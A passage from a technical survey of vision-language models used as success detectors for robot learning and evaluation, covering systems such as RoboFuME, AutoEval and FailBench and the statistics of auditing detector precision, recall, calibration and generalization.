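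The detector is MiniGPT-4, a VLM that judged these scenes poorly before fine-tuning. To fine-tune it, the team labelled the last three frames of every demonstration "yes" and all earlier frames "no", and added images of failures as further "no" examples. This avoids labelling each frame by hand, but it can mislabel some. If the operator kept recording after the lid was on the pot, the frames just before the last three also show a finished task, and the detector learns to reject them.

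Before practice began, the team trained two networks on the recordings, the policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The training method keeps the critic's estimates low for actions missing from the recordings, since there is no evidence about their results. A second training term keeps the policy close to the demonstrations.

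In RoboFuME's pot lid task, the policy first receives the instruction to put the lid on the pot. At every step, the detector gets the current camera image and a question that GPT-4 has written from the instruction, such as whether the lid is on the pot. If the detector gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", the reward is 1, the attempt ends, and the instruction changes to taking the lid off. If no "yes" comes within 150 steps, the instruction changes anyway so that the robot does not get stuck. The policy and the critic keep training throughout, so RoboFuME has no separate rounds of data collection and retraining.

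A run of 30,000 steps took two to four hours and included at least 200 attempts. People still had to reset the scene every 15 to 25 episodes for the cloth tasks and every 30 to 35 for the others.

The mean score over the five tasks rose from 50% after training on recordings alone to 76% after practice. The pot lid task improved most, from 8 successes in 20 trials to 19. Moving the pot to the rack went from 7 successes in 20 trials to 11, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The candy score is the share of candies that ended up in the right part of the tray, not a success rate.

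The policy improved even though the detector missed most successes. On the three tasks where Yang and colleagues compared it with a hand-written success check, it missed 60–81% of the successful states and accepted 1–6% of the unsuccessful ones. The rule that labels only the last three frames "yes" may explain some of the misses. In a simulated task, the policy did not improve when the team used an image classifier trained from scratch on the same data as the reward. The VLM's general pretraining therefore seems to have mattered, though the comparison covers only one task.

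Later experiments suggest that RoboFuME depends heavily on its demonstrations. In *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (2024), a new run of the system again improved on policies trained only on recordings, this time by 10–25%, but it did worse with fewer demonstrations. When Zhou and colleagues compared RoboFuME with SOAR, they removed the demonstrations completely, and RoboFuME scored zero on both test tasks. After the initial training, its policy could not pick up objects at all, so the detector had no successes to reward. This version of RoboFuME also had a larger vision network and trained on all of BridgeData V2, so it does not repeat the original experiment exactly.

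Tao and colleagues report that VLMs have since become more common as reward models for robots. They point out that a reward model must itself be trained before it can supervise a policy. In RoboFuME, this training required collecting examples for every new task.

### Scoring policies

Researchers also need to compare policies, and testing them by hand is slow. One comparison of OpenVLA, a policy that can attempt many tasks, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya et al., 2025) describes robot stations that run such tests around the clock without a person present. The stations use the verdicts to score a policy, not to train it.

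SOAR used one frozen VLM for every scene, whereas AutoEval fine-tunes a detector for each. A person steers the arm for less than ten minutes to collect about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which the team labels by hand. They then fine-tune PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM, to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" In a scene with a sink and a basket, the model can also answer "invalid", for instance when an eggplant is out of the robot's reach. The team uses a detector only if its accuracy exceeds 95%, which they check on about 100 new images and on live images while a person moves the robot. Otherwise, they add the images it got wrong to the training set and fine-tune it again.

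To test a policy, a researcher submits it through a web page. The arm runs it for a fixed number of steps (70 for the drawer, for example), and the detector judges the final image. A separate policy, fine-tuned on 50 to 100 demonstrations of tidying up, then resets the scene. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked, and if it didn't, the reset policy tries again. After about three failures in a row, the system messages a person on call. In one 24-hour run, a single station completed about 850 episodes and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this reduces human time by more than 99%, not counting the one to three hours of human work needed to set up each new task.

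The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.942 with scores from tests that people ran, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The comparison covered six policies and five tasks, with 50 trials for each combination. A second measure compares how the two methods rank the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in success rate between that policy and any other that the two methods rank in the opposite order. These gaps averaged 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so the methods mostly disagreed about policies that were nearly equal.

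The automatic system counted 408 successes in 1,500 trials, and people counted 379. The two counts gave the same order for the policies ranked third to sixth but reversed the top two. The automatic system put Open π0 ahead of MiniVLA by 141 successes to 128, while people put MiniVLA ahead by 127 to 126. The automatic count was higher in 10 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, lower in 2 and identical in 18, but both counts were zero in 10 of those 18. The largest gap was in cloth folding, where the system counted 12 successes for Open π0 and people counted 3. People counted a fold as a success if it went at least a quarter of the way across, which may be hard to judge from a single picture.

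A failed reset can also produce a false success. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials in which a policy had to put an eggplant in a sink, and found three that the system had wrongly scored as successes because the reset policy had failed to take the eggplant out beforehand. These trials began with the eggplant already in the sink, so the final image looked the same as after a real success. The rule that Du and colleagues used for their gear tasks would catch this error, because it requires a "no" at the start of the episode as well as a "yes" at the end.

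A robot system can also use scores to decide what to keep. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RPG, in which AI agents improve a robot's skills over 15 rounds of practice in simulation. The skills are pieces of code for actions such as picking up and placing an object, and a language model chooses which to run. The agents rewrite the code and the language model's prompt, but no model's weights change. In each round, the system tests every proposed revision on five episodes of each of 22 tasks. A revision remains a candidate only if the overall success rate rises and no task loses more than one success out of five. The system then merges the best revisions and applies the same test to the result.

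Mean success from new starting positions rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the fifteenth, and the final system succeeded in all 30 trials on a real robot, ten on each of three tasks. RPG checks success in the simulator with a short program for each task, not a learned detector. An AI agent wrote these programs, and people reviewed them before practice began. A revision can pass with a single extra success in 110 episodes, so one false acceptance by a learned detector could let a useless revision through.

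### The systems side by side

No loop with a learned detector came close to fifteen rounds. SOAR and RoboCat each retrained once, and RoboFuME practised for a few hours without separate rounds. These results therefore give little evidence about how errors build up over many rounds. In every case, the developers measured their own system.

| System | Year | Judge: tuned or frozen | Input to the judge | What an acceptance triggers | Gain | Rounds | Who measured the gain |
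|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR, Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | Frozen VLM | Last frame and a question | The episode joins the training set | Mean success 28% to 57% over ten scenes | One | The developers, on real robots in the practice scenes |
| RoboCat, Bousmalis and colleagues | 2023 | Image classifiers trained on labelled episodes, no language | Camera images | A reset or a different policy, and a wider choice of goal pictures in training | Better on existing tasks, easier adaptation to new ones | One | The developers, who counted successes by hand |
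| CoachSI, Tao and colleagues | 2026 | No learned detector; the benchmark's success check | Simulator state | The episode joins the training set under its original instruction | 47.4% to 59.3% in unseen scenes (56.8% with an image-only coach) | One | The developers, with the benchmark's check |
| RoboFuME, Yang and colleagues | 2023 | Tuned VLM | Current frame and a question | A reward of 1, the end of the attempt and the start of the reset | Mean score 50% to 76% over five tasks | One continuous run of 30,000 steps | The developers, with 20 trials per task |
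| AutoEval, Zhou and colleagues | 2025 | Tuned VLM, one per scene | Final image and a question | One more success in the policy's score | None, since the policy does not train; correlation of 0.942 with human tests | None | The developers, against tests that people ran |
| RPG, Wang and colleagues | 2026 | No learned detector; programs that people reviewed | Simulator record of the episode | One more success for the revision under test | 28.6% to 95.0% on 22 simulated tasks | 15 | The developers, with the same programs |

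## How are a detector's precision and recall measured?

In an *audit*, people measure a detector's errors by watching a sample of the episodes it classified and comparing its output with what happened. Zhou and colleagues audited CogVLM, the frozen VLM in SOAR, by labelling 546 of the episodes their robots had collected. CogVLM had an accuracy of 78.87%, a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.0.

### Rebuilding the audit

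Those three figures are enough to reconstruct an approximate table of verdicts and outcomes. An accuracy of 78.87% means about 115 wrong verdicts. A recall of 1.0 means that CogVLM rejected almost no real successes, so nearly all the wrong verdicts were false acceptances. At a precision of 0.63, false acceptances make up 37% of accepted episodes, so CogVLM accepted about 311 episodes, of which about 196 were real successes. The remaining 235 or so episodes were failures that it rejected.

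| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM accepts | 196 | 115 | 311 |
| CogVLM rejects | 0 | 235 | 235 |
| Total | 196 | 350 | 546 |

The counts are approximate because no exact table of counts matches the published figures. With 431 correct verdicts the accuracy would be 78.94%, and with 430 it would be 78.75%. The recall is also uncertain, because if 1.0 was rounded to one decimal place, CogVLM could have missed as many as nine successes.

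The false positive rate in the table is 115 out of 350, or 33%. If the episodes are independent, sampling error alone gives that rate a 95% range of about 28% to 38%. Episodes from the same tabletop with the same objects tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Precision depends on the policy

Precision describes a detector and a policy together. Let *s* be the policy's true success rate, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Out of *N* attempts, *sN* succeed and the detector accepts *rsN* of them. The other (1 − *s*)*N* fail, and it accepts *f*(1 − *s*)*N* of those. Precision is the successes' share of everything accepted:

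$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs + f(1-s)}$$

The table below applies this formula to 1,000 attempts, using the error rates from SOAR's audit (*r* = 1 and *f* = 0.33).

| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 297 | 25% |
| 36%, as in the audit | 360 | 211 | 63% |
| 57% | 570 | 142 | 80% |
| 90% | 900 | 33 | 96% |

A detector with fixed error rates is least precise when the policy is weakest, which is also when a robot has the most to gain from practice. CogVLM's precision would have risen from 54% to 80% if its error rates had stayed the same while practice raised SOAR's success rate from 28% to 57%. A loop that starts from a weak policy would therefore collect its least reliable data in the first round.

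The rule is simpler when written as the ratio of accepted successes to accepted failures. Before the verdict, the odds of success are *s* to 1 − *s*, and an acceptance multiplies them by *r*/*f*, which is about 3 for CogVLM. Suppose a team wants 95% precision, or 19 accepted successes for every accepted failure. If the policy succeeds nine times in ten, a detector with perfect recall could accept up to 47% of failures and still reach that target. If the policy succeeds once in ten, the detector could accept only about 0.6%.

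### Accuracy on a lopsided test set

RoboFAC-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to detect and explain robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set of 1,204 real recordings. Of these, 960 are failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would score 79.7%.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested the model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. With those error rates, its accuracy on the published test set's mix of failures and successes would be 81.1%, close to the published 80.6%, so almost all of the published score comes from that mix. ViFailback, another benchmark of robot failures, has 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" scores 89.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM, has a published score of 90.0% on it.

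Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving successes and failures equal weight. It equals (*r* + 1 − *f*)/2, where *r* is also called the *sensitivity* and 1 − *f* the *specificity*. RoboFAC-7B has a sensitivity of 6.7% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 53.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. CogVLM's balanced accuracy on SOAR's audit is about 84%, which is higher than its plain accuracy because most of the audited episodes were failures and CogVLM was less accurate on failures than on successes.

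Balanced accuracy does not distinguish between false acceptances and false rejections. A detector that accepted 67% of successes and no failures would also score about 84%, but every episode it accepted would be a real success. That detector would be a much better filter for imitation learning than CogVLM, so a team choosing a filter needs both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

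Balanced accuracy is undefined for a test set that contains only one kind of outcome. One of Navasardyan and colleagues' sources consists of 30 failures, so for that source they report the share of failures that each model caught, which is 100% for RoboFAC-7B. Researchers who study failure detection often call this share "recall" too, which can mislead readers who expect the word to refer to successes.

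### Thresholds and AUROC

Many detectors return a probability, so their recall and false positive rate depend on the threshold for accepting an attempt. Suppose a detector scores five attempts at the carrot task. The three real successes get 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the two failures get 0.70 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts all three successes and one failure, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 rejects that failure but also one success, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 67%.

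AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. If each success is paired with each failure, the area equals the share of pairs in which the success scores higher. The five attempts form six pairs, and the success scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

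A detector can rank episodes well and still give poor verdicts at a fixed threshold. Chen gave several models four frames from each of 268 episodes recorded with the SO-101 arm and used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 and TypeSafe Jev 1.14, a model built to return decisions, ranked the episodes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.978 and 0.975, but their balanced accuracies at that threshold were 91.9% and 82.9%. A better threshold would probably close much of the gap, though a team would have to choose it on episodes not used in the final test.

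SOAR could not set a stricter threshold in this way because CogVLM's answers came without a score.

### Whether the probabilities match the outcomes

A well-calibrated detector's probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the episodes it scores at 0.8 are successes. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Chen sorts the episodes into ten equal-width bins by score and computes

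$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b - c_b \rvert$$

where *n* is the total number of episodes, *n*_b is the number in bin *b*, *c*_b is their average score and *o*_b is the share that succeeded. Suppose 40 of the 268 episodes have scores between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85, and 30 of them succeeded. The gap in that bin is 0.10, and it adds 0.015 to the total. Chen's detector had an ECE of 0.032 on these episodes, while the model it started from had 0.114. On episodes from unfamiliar laboratories, the ECE of Chen's detector was 0.148.

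A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. Of the 268 episodes, 111 succeeded, so a program that gave every episode a score of 0.41 would have an ECE close to zero without distinguishing successes from failures. The *Brier score* penalizes such a program. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The program would get 0.24, and Chen's detector got 0.033.

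*Temperature scaling* sets the temperature *T* in Chen's formula after training. Values above 1 move the probability towards 0.5, and values below 1 move it away. Chen chose the *T* that minimised the *negative log-likelihood* on validation episodes. Each episode adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the real outcome, so a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the episode succeeded and 2.3 if it failed. The best *T* was 0.9, so the original probabilities were slightly too close to 0.5 on the validation data.

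Temperature scaling does not change the order of the episodes, so the AUROC stays the same. It also leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, because the higher of the two raw scores stays higher. Verdicts at other thresholds can change. For example, an episode whose raw scores differ by 2 gets 0.88 at *T* = 1 and 0.90 at *T* = 0.9, so it could pass a threshold of 0.9 only after scaling. A single temperature also cannot correct a detector whose probabilities are all too low, since it moves scores on either side of 0.5 in opposite directions.

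### From verdicts back to the true success rate

A team that knows a detector's error rates can estimate how often the policy really succeeded. The accepted share *q* consists of accepted successes and accepted failures, so *q* = *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives

$$s = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers. In SOAR's audit, CogVLM accepted 57% of the episodes. The formula corrects this to a success rate of 36%, which matches the human labels.

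The formula gives a very different answer for the full dataset that Zhou and colleagues released, which has 30,582 episodes. CogVLM accepted 10,018 of them, or 32.8%. The audited false positive rate is 32.9%, so the estimated success rate is −0.1%. This would mean that the robots almost never succeeded and nearly every accepted episode was a failure, which cannot be right because people found about 196 real successes among just 546 episodes. Sampling error does not explain the result, since even a false positive rate of 28%, the low end of the range, would raise the estimate to only about 7%. The audited error rates therefore cannot hold across the whole dataset.

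The audited episodes were not typical of the dataset. A random sample of 546 would have contained about 179 accepted episodes, give or take 20, but the audit had about 311. Perhaps the team deliberately included similar numbers of accepted and rejected episodes. If so, the 63% precision could still apply to the whole dataset, because precision concerns only accepted episodes. About 6,300 of the 10,018 accepted episodes would then be real successes and 3,700 would be failures, which implies a true success rate of 21% and a false positive rate of 15%. Alternatively, the audited episodes may have come from scenes where CogVLM was unusually lenient.

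Other figures from SOAR suggest that CogVLM's false positive rate varied a great deal. On an unfamiliar table with unfamiliar objects, CogVLM accepted 26.1% of the episodes. If it had accepted 33% of failures there, and an even larger share of successes, it would have accepted at least 33% of the episodes. Zhou and colleagues also tried a policy that acted directly on the instruction, without generated pictures. With unfamiliar objects, its movements had no clear purpose, and CogVLM counted no successes in two hours. Failures are easy to recognise when the arm never touches the lemon, and difficult when it drops the lemon against the edge of the plate.

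Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in simulation in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. A robot arm had to release a cube in a tray, and a frozen VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the final image from a low front camera. The policy trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge's mistakes could not influence it. Success was 67% without training and averaged 97% over the training rounds. In some failures, called hovers, the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The judge accepted 31% of hovers from the untrained policy and 50% of those from the improving one (a 19-point difference, 95% interval 10 to 28).

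The judge had not changed. Training removed most of the high hovers, so a larger share of the remaining hovers were below the rim of the tray, where the rim hides the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. An earlier test set for the same task and camera had included only hovers above the rim. The judge accepted no failures in that set, so its measured false positive rate there was zero.

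Accepted hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, because the better policy hovered much less often. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers, along with the range of failures the audit covered. The experiment used one simple controller with a few adjustable settings, and part of the increase appeared even when the controller was refitted to all its attempts, successful or not. The size of the effect may therefore differ on other robots, but the example shows that a fixed judge's error rate can change.

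An audit can support a claim about a whole dataset if its episodes are a random sample of that dataset. A quick check is to compare the accepted share in the sample with the accepted share overall, and in SOAR's audit the two don't match. A team that prefers to label more accepted episodes than rejected ones can record the two sampling rates and weight the results accordingly. Labellers should also not see the detector's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked a language model's judgements of recommended titles against human labels, and acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict and biased labellers towards it.

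### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Several statistical methods use a small set of human labels to correct a large number of automatic verdicts. Researchers developed the versions described here for language models that judge text, but the formulas apply to any yes-or-no verdict. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a method called PPI++, which estimates the success rate as

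$$\hat{s} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(q - q_a)$$

Here *ȳ* is the share of real successes in the audited sample, *q*_a is the share of that sample that the detector accepted, and *q* is the share of the full dataset that it accepted. The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as stable as possible. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 1, it is the detector's acceptance rate on the full dataset minus the amount by which its acceptance rate exceeded the real success rate in the audited sample.

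*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which uses the audit to estimate how likely a real success is given each verdict. For a yes-or-no detector, the estimated success rate is the accepted share multiplied by the precision, plus any successes expected among the rejected episodes. The table below applies each method to SOAR's released dataset.

| Method | What must be the same in the audit and the dataset | Estimated true success rate |
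|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The success rate | 36% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | Recall and false positive rate | About 0% |
| PPI++ with λ = 1 | The excess of acceptances over successes | 12% |
| Precision applied to accepted episodes | Precision, and the share of successes among rejected episodes | 21% |

These methods would give similar estimates if the audit sample were random. Here the estimates differ widely, which is another sign that the sample was unrepresentative, and the arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which is closest.

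The methods also differ in whether a team can reuse an audit after retraining the policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can apply one set of human labels to several models, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ needs labels for each model under evaluation, which for a robot means new labels after each round of retraining. Reuse takes less labeling, but Guan and colleagues' hovers show how the error rates can change between rounds.

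The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes unstable when a detector barely distinguishes successes from failures. It divides by *r* − *f*, which is only 0.067 for RoboFAC-7B on Navasardyan and colleagues' sample, so it would multiply any error in *q* by 15. Having too few human labels also makes the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human labels of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to allocate human labels that shortens it.

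Some analyses replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this. It used a language model to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs, and applied them to 65,704. It describes one part of this extrapolation as plausible but untested. For SOAR, replacing −0.1% with zero would hide the indication that the audit did not match the data.

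### Checking only the final scores

AutoEval's correlation of 0.942 with human tests is evidence that the system ranks policies well, but it is little evidence of how often the detector itself errs. A detector accepts a share *q* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*s* of trials, where *s* is the policy's true success rate, *r* is the share of successes accepted and *f* is the share of failures accepted. If *r* and *f* are the same for every policy and *r* is greater than *f*, *q* rises linearly with *s*. With enough trials, even a detector that accepted every success and 33% of failures would therefore have a correlation of 1 with human scores, but a filter that used it would pass those failures on to training.

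Comparing total success counts leaves the same uncertainty. AutoEval counted 408 successes where people counted 379. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 2.6% would produce this gap, and its precision would be 93%. A detector with 90% recall and a 6% false positive rate would produce the same gap, because many of its false acceptances and false rejections would cancel out, but its precision would be 84%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports a real case of such canceling, in which a judge made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so its total was off by only 8.

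The problem is clearest with the weakest policies. AutoEval counted 10 successes in 250 trials for Octo, a small policy, while people counted 2. If the human figure is close to the truth, about eight of the ten automatic successes were false, although chance may explain part of the difference. The detector did not cause every error in the final scores. For example, some false successes in the eggplant trials followed a failed reset.

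Zhou and colleagues tested each detector separately, but their 95% accuracy requirement does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that AutoEval's comparison with human scores does not isolate the detector. They raise a related concern about WorldGym, which tests robot policies in generated video. Its developers measured GPT-4o's balanced accuracy as 0.89 on real robot recordings, then used it to judge generated ones.

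AutoEval's human and automatic tests were separate sets of trials, so they cannot be used to tabulate the detector's verdicts against actual outcomes. Labelling the final images from the automatic trials by hand would have made this possible, and at five seconds per image, one person could have labelled all 1,500 in about two hours.

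## How well do detectors judge robots and tasks they were not tuned on?

AutoEval fine-tuned a new detector for every scene and tested it in that scene. A team that downloads a finished detector has a harder problem, because the detector's training data may not include the team's robot, cameras or tasks. Fine-tuning helps a great deal on familiar robots and tasks, but most of the gain disappears on unfamiliar ones, where a good general-purpose VLM often does as well or better.

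### New camera views and extra objects

Du and colleagues wanted a detector that could handle ordinary changes in a laboratory. They fine-tuned Flamingo on video of the gear tasks from a camera at the front of the basket, then tested it on episodes filmed from the back and on episodes with two extra pegs and a board in the basket. They compared it with six classifiers, one per gear task, each adapted from a small network pretrained on labelled photographs. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each approach, averaged over the six tasks.

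| Test | Purpose-built classifiers | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera and scene | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Back camera | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Extra objects | 87.6% | 88.8% |

The first row overstates how well both approaches work, because that test set contained all the training episodes and only 2,076 others. When the camera moved, the classifiers scored close to chance on three of the six tasks, and Flamingo beat them on five. With the extra objects, Flamingo lost at most 4.5 points on any task. The classifiers lost between 4 and 27 points, but they still beat Flamingo on all three removal tasks because they had started with higher scores.

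Du and colleagues attribute Flamingo's stability to its varied pretraining. That is plausible, but the two approaches also differ in size, design and input (video clips versus single frames), so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

These tests changed the images but kept the same robot, gears and tasks. In the simulated household, the team also tried new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training data included arcs and triangles but no squares. Flamingo's balanced accuracy on these tasks was 59.3%, better than the 49.9% of a purpose-built model but far below the 88% that human raters reached. On familiar tasks performed by new agents, it scored 85.0%, about the same as the 83.4% it scored on agents from its training data. The result on new agents is encouraging for an improvement loop, in which the policy changes every round while the tasks may stay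 the same.

The videos of everyday life were even harder. After fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from new videos. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50%, or 52% with four worked examples in the prompt.

### A familiar robot

Chen makes the strongest recent case for fine-tuning because the detector and the model it started from were given the same images and text. The starting model, JEV-27B-VL, is a VLM that already had an adapter for giving decisions but no robot-specific training. On 268 episodes from the SO-101 arm, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. The 95% interval for the gain is 3.0 to 11.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

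The 268 test episodes came from recording sessions outside the training set, but six of the eight tasks and some of the physical setups appear in both. Chen kept the other two tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, out of the robot training data. Of the 80 test episodes for those two tasks, the fine-tuned detector judged 74 correctly and the starting model 73. Most of the seven-point gain therefore came from tasks the detector had already trained on.

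A detector can also need very little data when the setting is familiar. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, the VLM that RoboFuME used, on demonstrations from a UR5, an industrial robot arm. Five demonstrations raised balanced accuracy from 49% to 92% on sweeping a cloth across a table, and from 56% to 94% on putting one cup into another. The test had only 100 images, and accuracy was lower with ten demonstrations (86% and 91%), which suggests the scores are noisy. The "failure" images were also earlier moments from successful demonstrations, so the detector had to tell finished from unfinished, which is easier than telling a good placement from a bad one.

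Sudhakar and colleagues report that a critic tuned on one policy's successes and failures detected subtle differences between good and bad outcomes better than earlier models that score progress.

### Fourteen sources and thirteen detectors

Most detectors have a published score only on data from the project that produced them. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench, released in September 2026, to test how well detectors perform on other data. They screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, of which 12 came from real robots and two from simulators. Each collection had to show a robot's full attempts at a task, include outcome labels, and add a robot, a type of task or a type of failure that the set lacked. FailBench contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, and uses the original projects' labels.

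Three quarters of the failures were unplanned mistakes by a policy or a person steering the arm. People staged the rest or created them afterwards by editing a recording or a label. This matters because editing can leave traces, and a detector can score well by recognising them.

The researchers checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than judging ordinary recordings, which include ambiguous cases. The benchmark's tasks range from kitchen chores and picking items out of bins to fitting parts on an assembly board, but every robot in it is a tabletop arm with a two-fingered gripper.

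Navasardyan and colleagues tested six general-purpose VLMs, two VLMs trained for general robot work, and five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Each detector used its developers' recommended prompt and settings where available. Models that accept video received the whole clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. The main score is balanced accuracy on each source, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, so a source with 60 attempts counts as much as one with 300.

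The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, scored 0.75. Both were rerun for a later experiment and scored 0.773 and 0.768, so their order means little. The specialists scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Every general-purpose model beat all the specialists except the smallest general-purpose one, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which scored 0.53.

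Size could explain part of that gap, since the specialists have three to eight billion parameters and Gemma has 31 billion. Comparing each specialist with the model its developers started from is fairer.

| Specialist | Specialist's score | Starting model | Starting model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 | −0.002 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 | −0.057 |
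| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 | −0.088 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 | −0.040 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 | −0.003 |

All five specialists scored below their starting models. (Differences are calculated from unrounded scores.) FailSense, the detector from *I-FailSense*, nearly tied with its starting model, but both did no better than guessing, so the result shows only that neither could do the task. RoboReward and ViFailback lost between five and nine points, which is the strongest evidence here that fine-tuning can hurt performance on data it did not use.

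Guardian's average was close to its starting model's, but it did much better on some sources and much worse on others. On attempts from BridgeData V2 it scored 0.85, against 0.56 for its starting model, and was the best of the 13 detectors, including Gemini. Pacaud and colleagues, who built Guardian, had trained it on failures made by editing BridgeData V2 recordings. This source contains failures of the same kind, so Guardian may partly be recognising the editing. On a second set from the same team, filmed with a UR5 arm, it scored 0.74 against its starting model's 0.58. When Navasardyan and colleagues dropped those two sources, Guardian's average fell to 0.596 and its starting model's rose to 0.639.

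They count both sources as familiar to Guardian. Pacaud and colleagues instead list the UR5 set among three real-robot tests that were new to the model, and they report the best results to date on all three. The UR5 gain is therefore some evidence that fine-tuning can carry over to a new robot. Another of the three tests is RoboFail, a set of staged kitchen mistakes. FailBench includes 30 failures from RoboFail, and Guardian caught nine of them. This may partly differ from Pacaud and colleagues' result because Guardian was built to check single steps of a plan, while each FailBench question covers a whole attempt.

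A flaw in the scoring probably doesn't explain the specialists' low marks. Navasardyan and colleagues reproduced Guardian's published result on BridgeData V2 (0.85) and came close on the UR5 set (0.74 against a published 0.77).

### From one robot to another

Chen's detector did not keep its advantage on new robots either. On 459 episodes from eight groups that differ in laboratory, robot, camera position or scene, the fine-tuned detector had an AUROC of 0.890 and a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, against 0.900 and 79.4% for the starting model on the same images. The 95% interval for the AUROC difference, −0.022 to 0.003, includes zero, so the result shows no benefit from fine-tuning but does not establish harm. One group supplies 218 of the episodes, and the interval does not account for differences between groups, so results could easily differ with another robot or laboratory.

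The probabilities were also less well calibrated on the new robots, with an expected calibration error of 0.148, compared with 0.032 on the SO-101 arm. They were usually too low, so a team that kept the threshold at 0.5 would discard some real successes. Chen does not report the starting model's calibration error on these episodes, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the fine-tuning and how much from the change of robot.

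A smaller experiment by Luo shows a more complete failure. Luo trained a detector on 400 demonstrations from BridgeData V2, which covers 24 environments, and tested it on the UR5's cloth-sweeping task. Balanced accuracy was 52%. The detector rejected 94% of the successful images and accepted only 2% of the others, so a robot relying on it would have discarded nearly all its successful episodes. Adding the 400 demonstrations to 25 from the UR5 lowered balanced accuracy from 95% to 90%. That is a difference of only a few images in a small test, but it suggests that the extra data from elsewhere did not help.

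The detector trained on BridgeData V2 scored 70.3% on unseen tasks from that dataset, down from 87.6% on its training tasks. A detector tuned on two of the UR5 tasks could not judge two other tasks at the same table. Luo concludes that one or two skills are too few to learn from.

Luo also altered the test images with rotation, blur, cropping, added shapes and changes of brightness. Balanced accuracy on the cloth task fell from 95% to 75%, entirely because the detector rejected more real successes. Rewording the instruction in eight ways lowered balanced accuracy by one point. These results suggest that the model's vision limits it more than its understanding of language, although eight versions of a single instruction are a weak test. Chen lists sensitivity to rewording as a known weakness of such models but did not test for it.

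### Why fine-tuning looks good in some tests and bad in others

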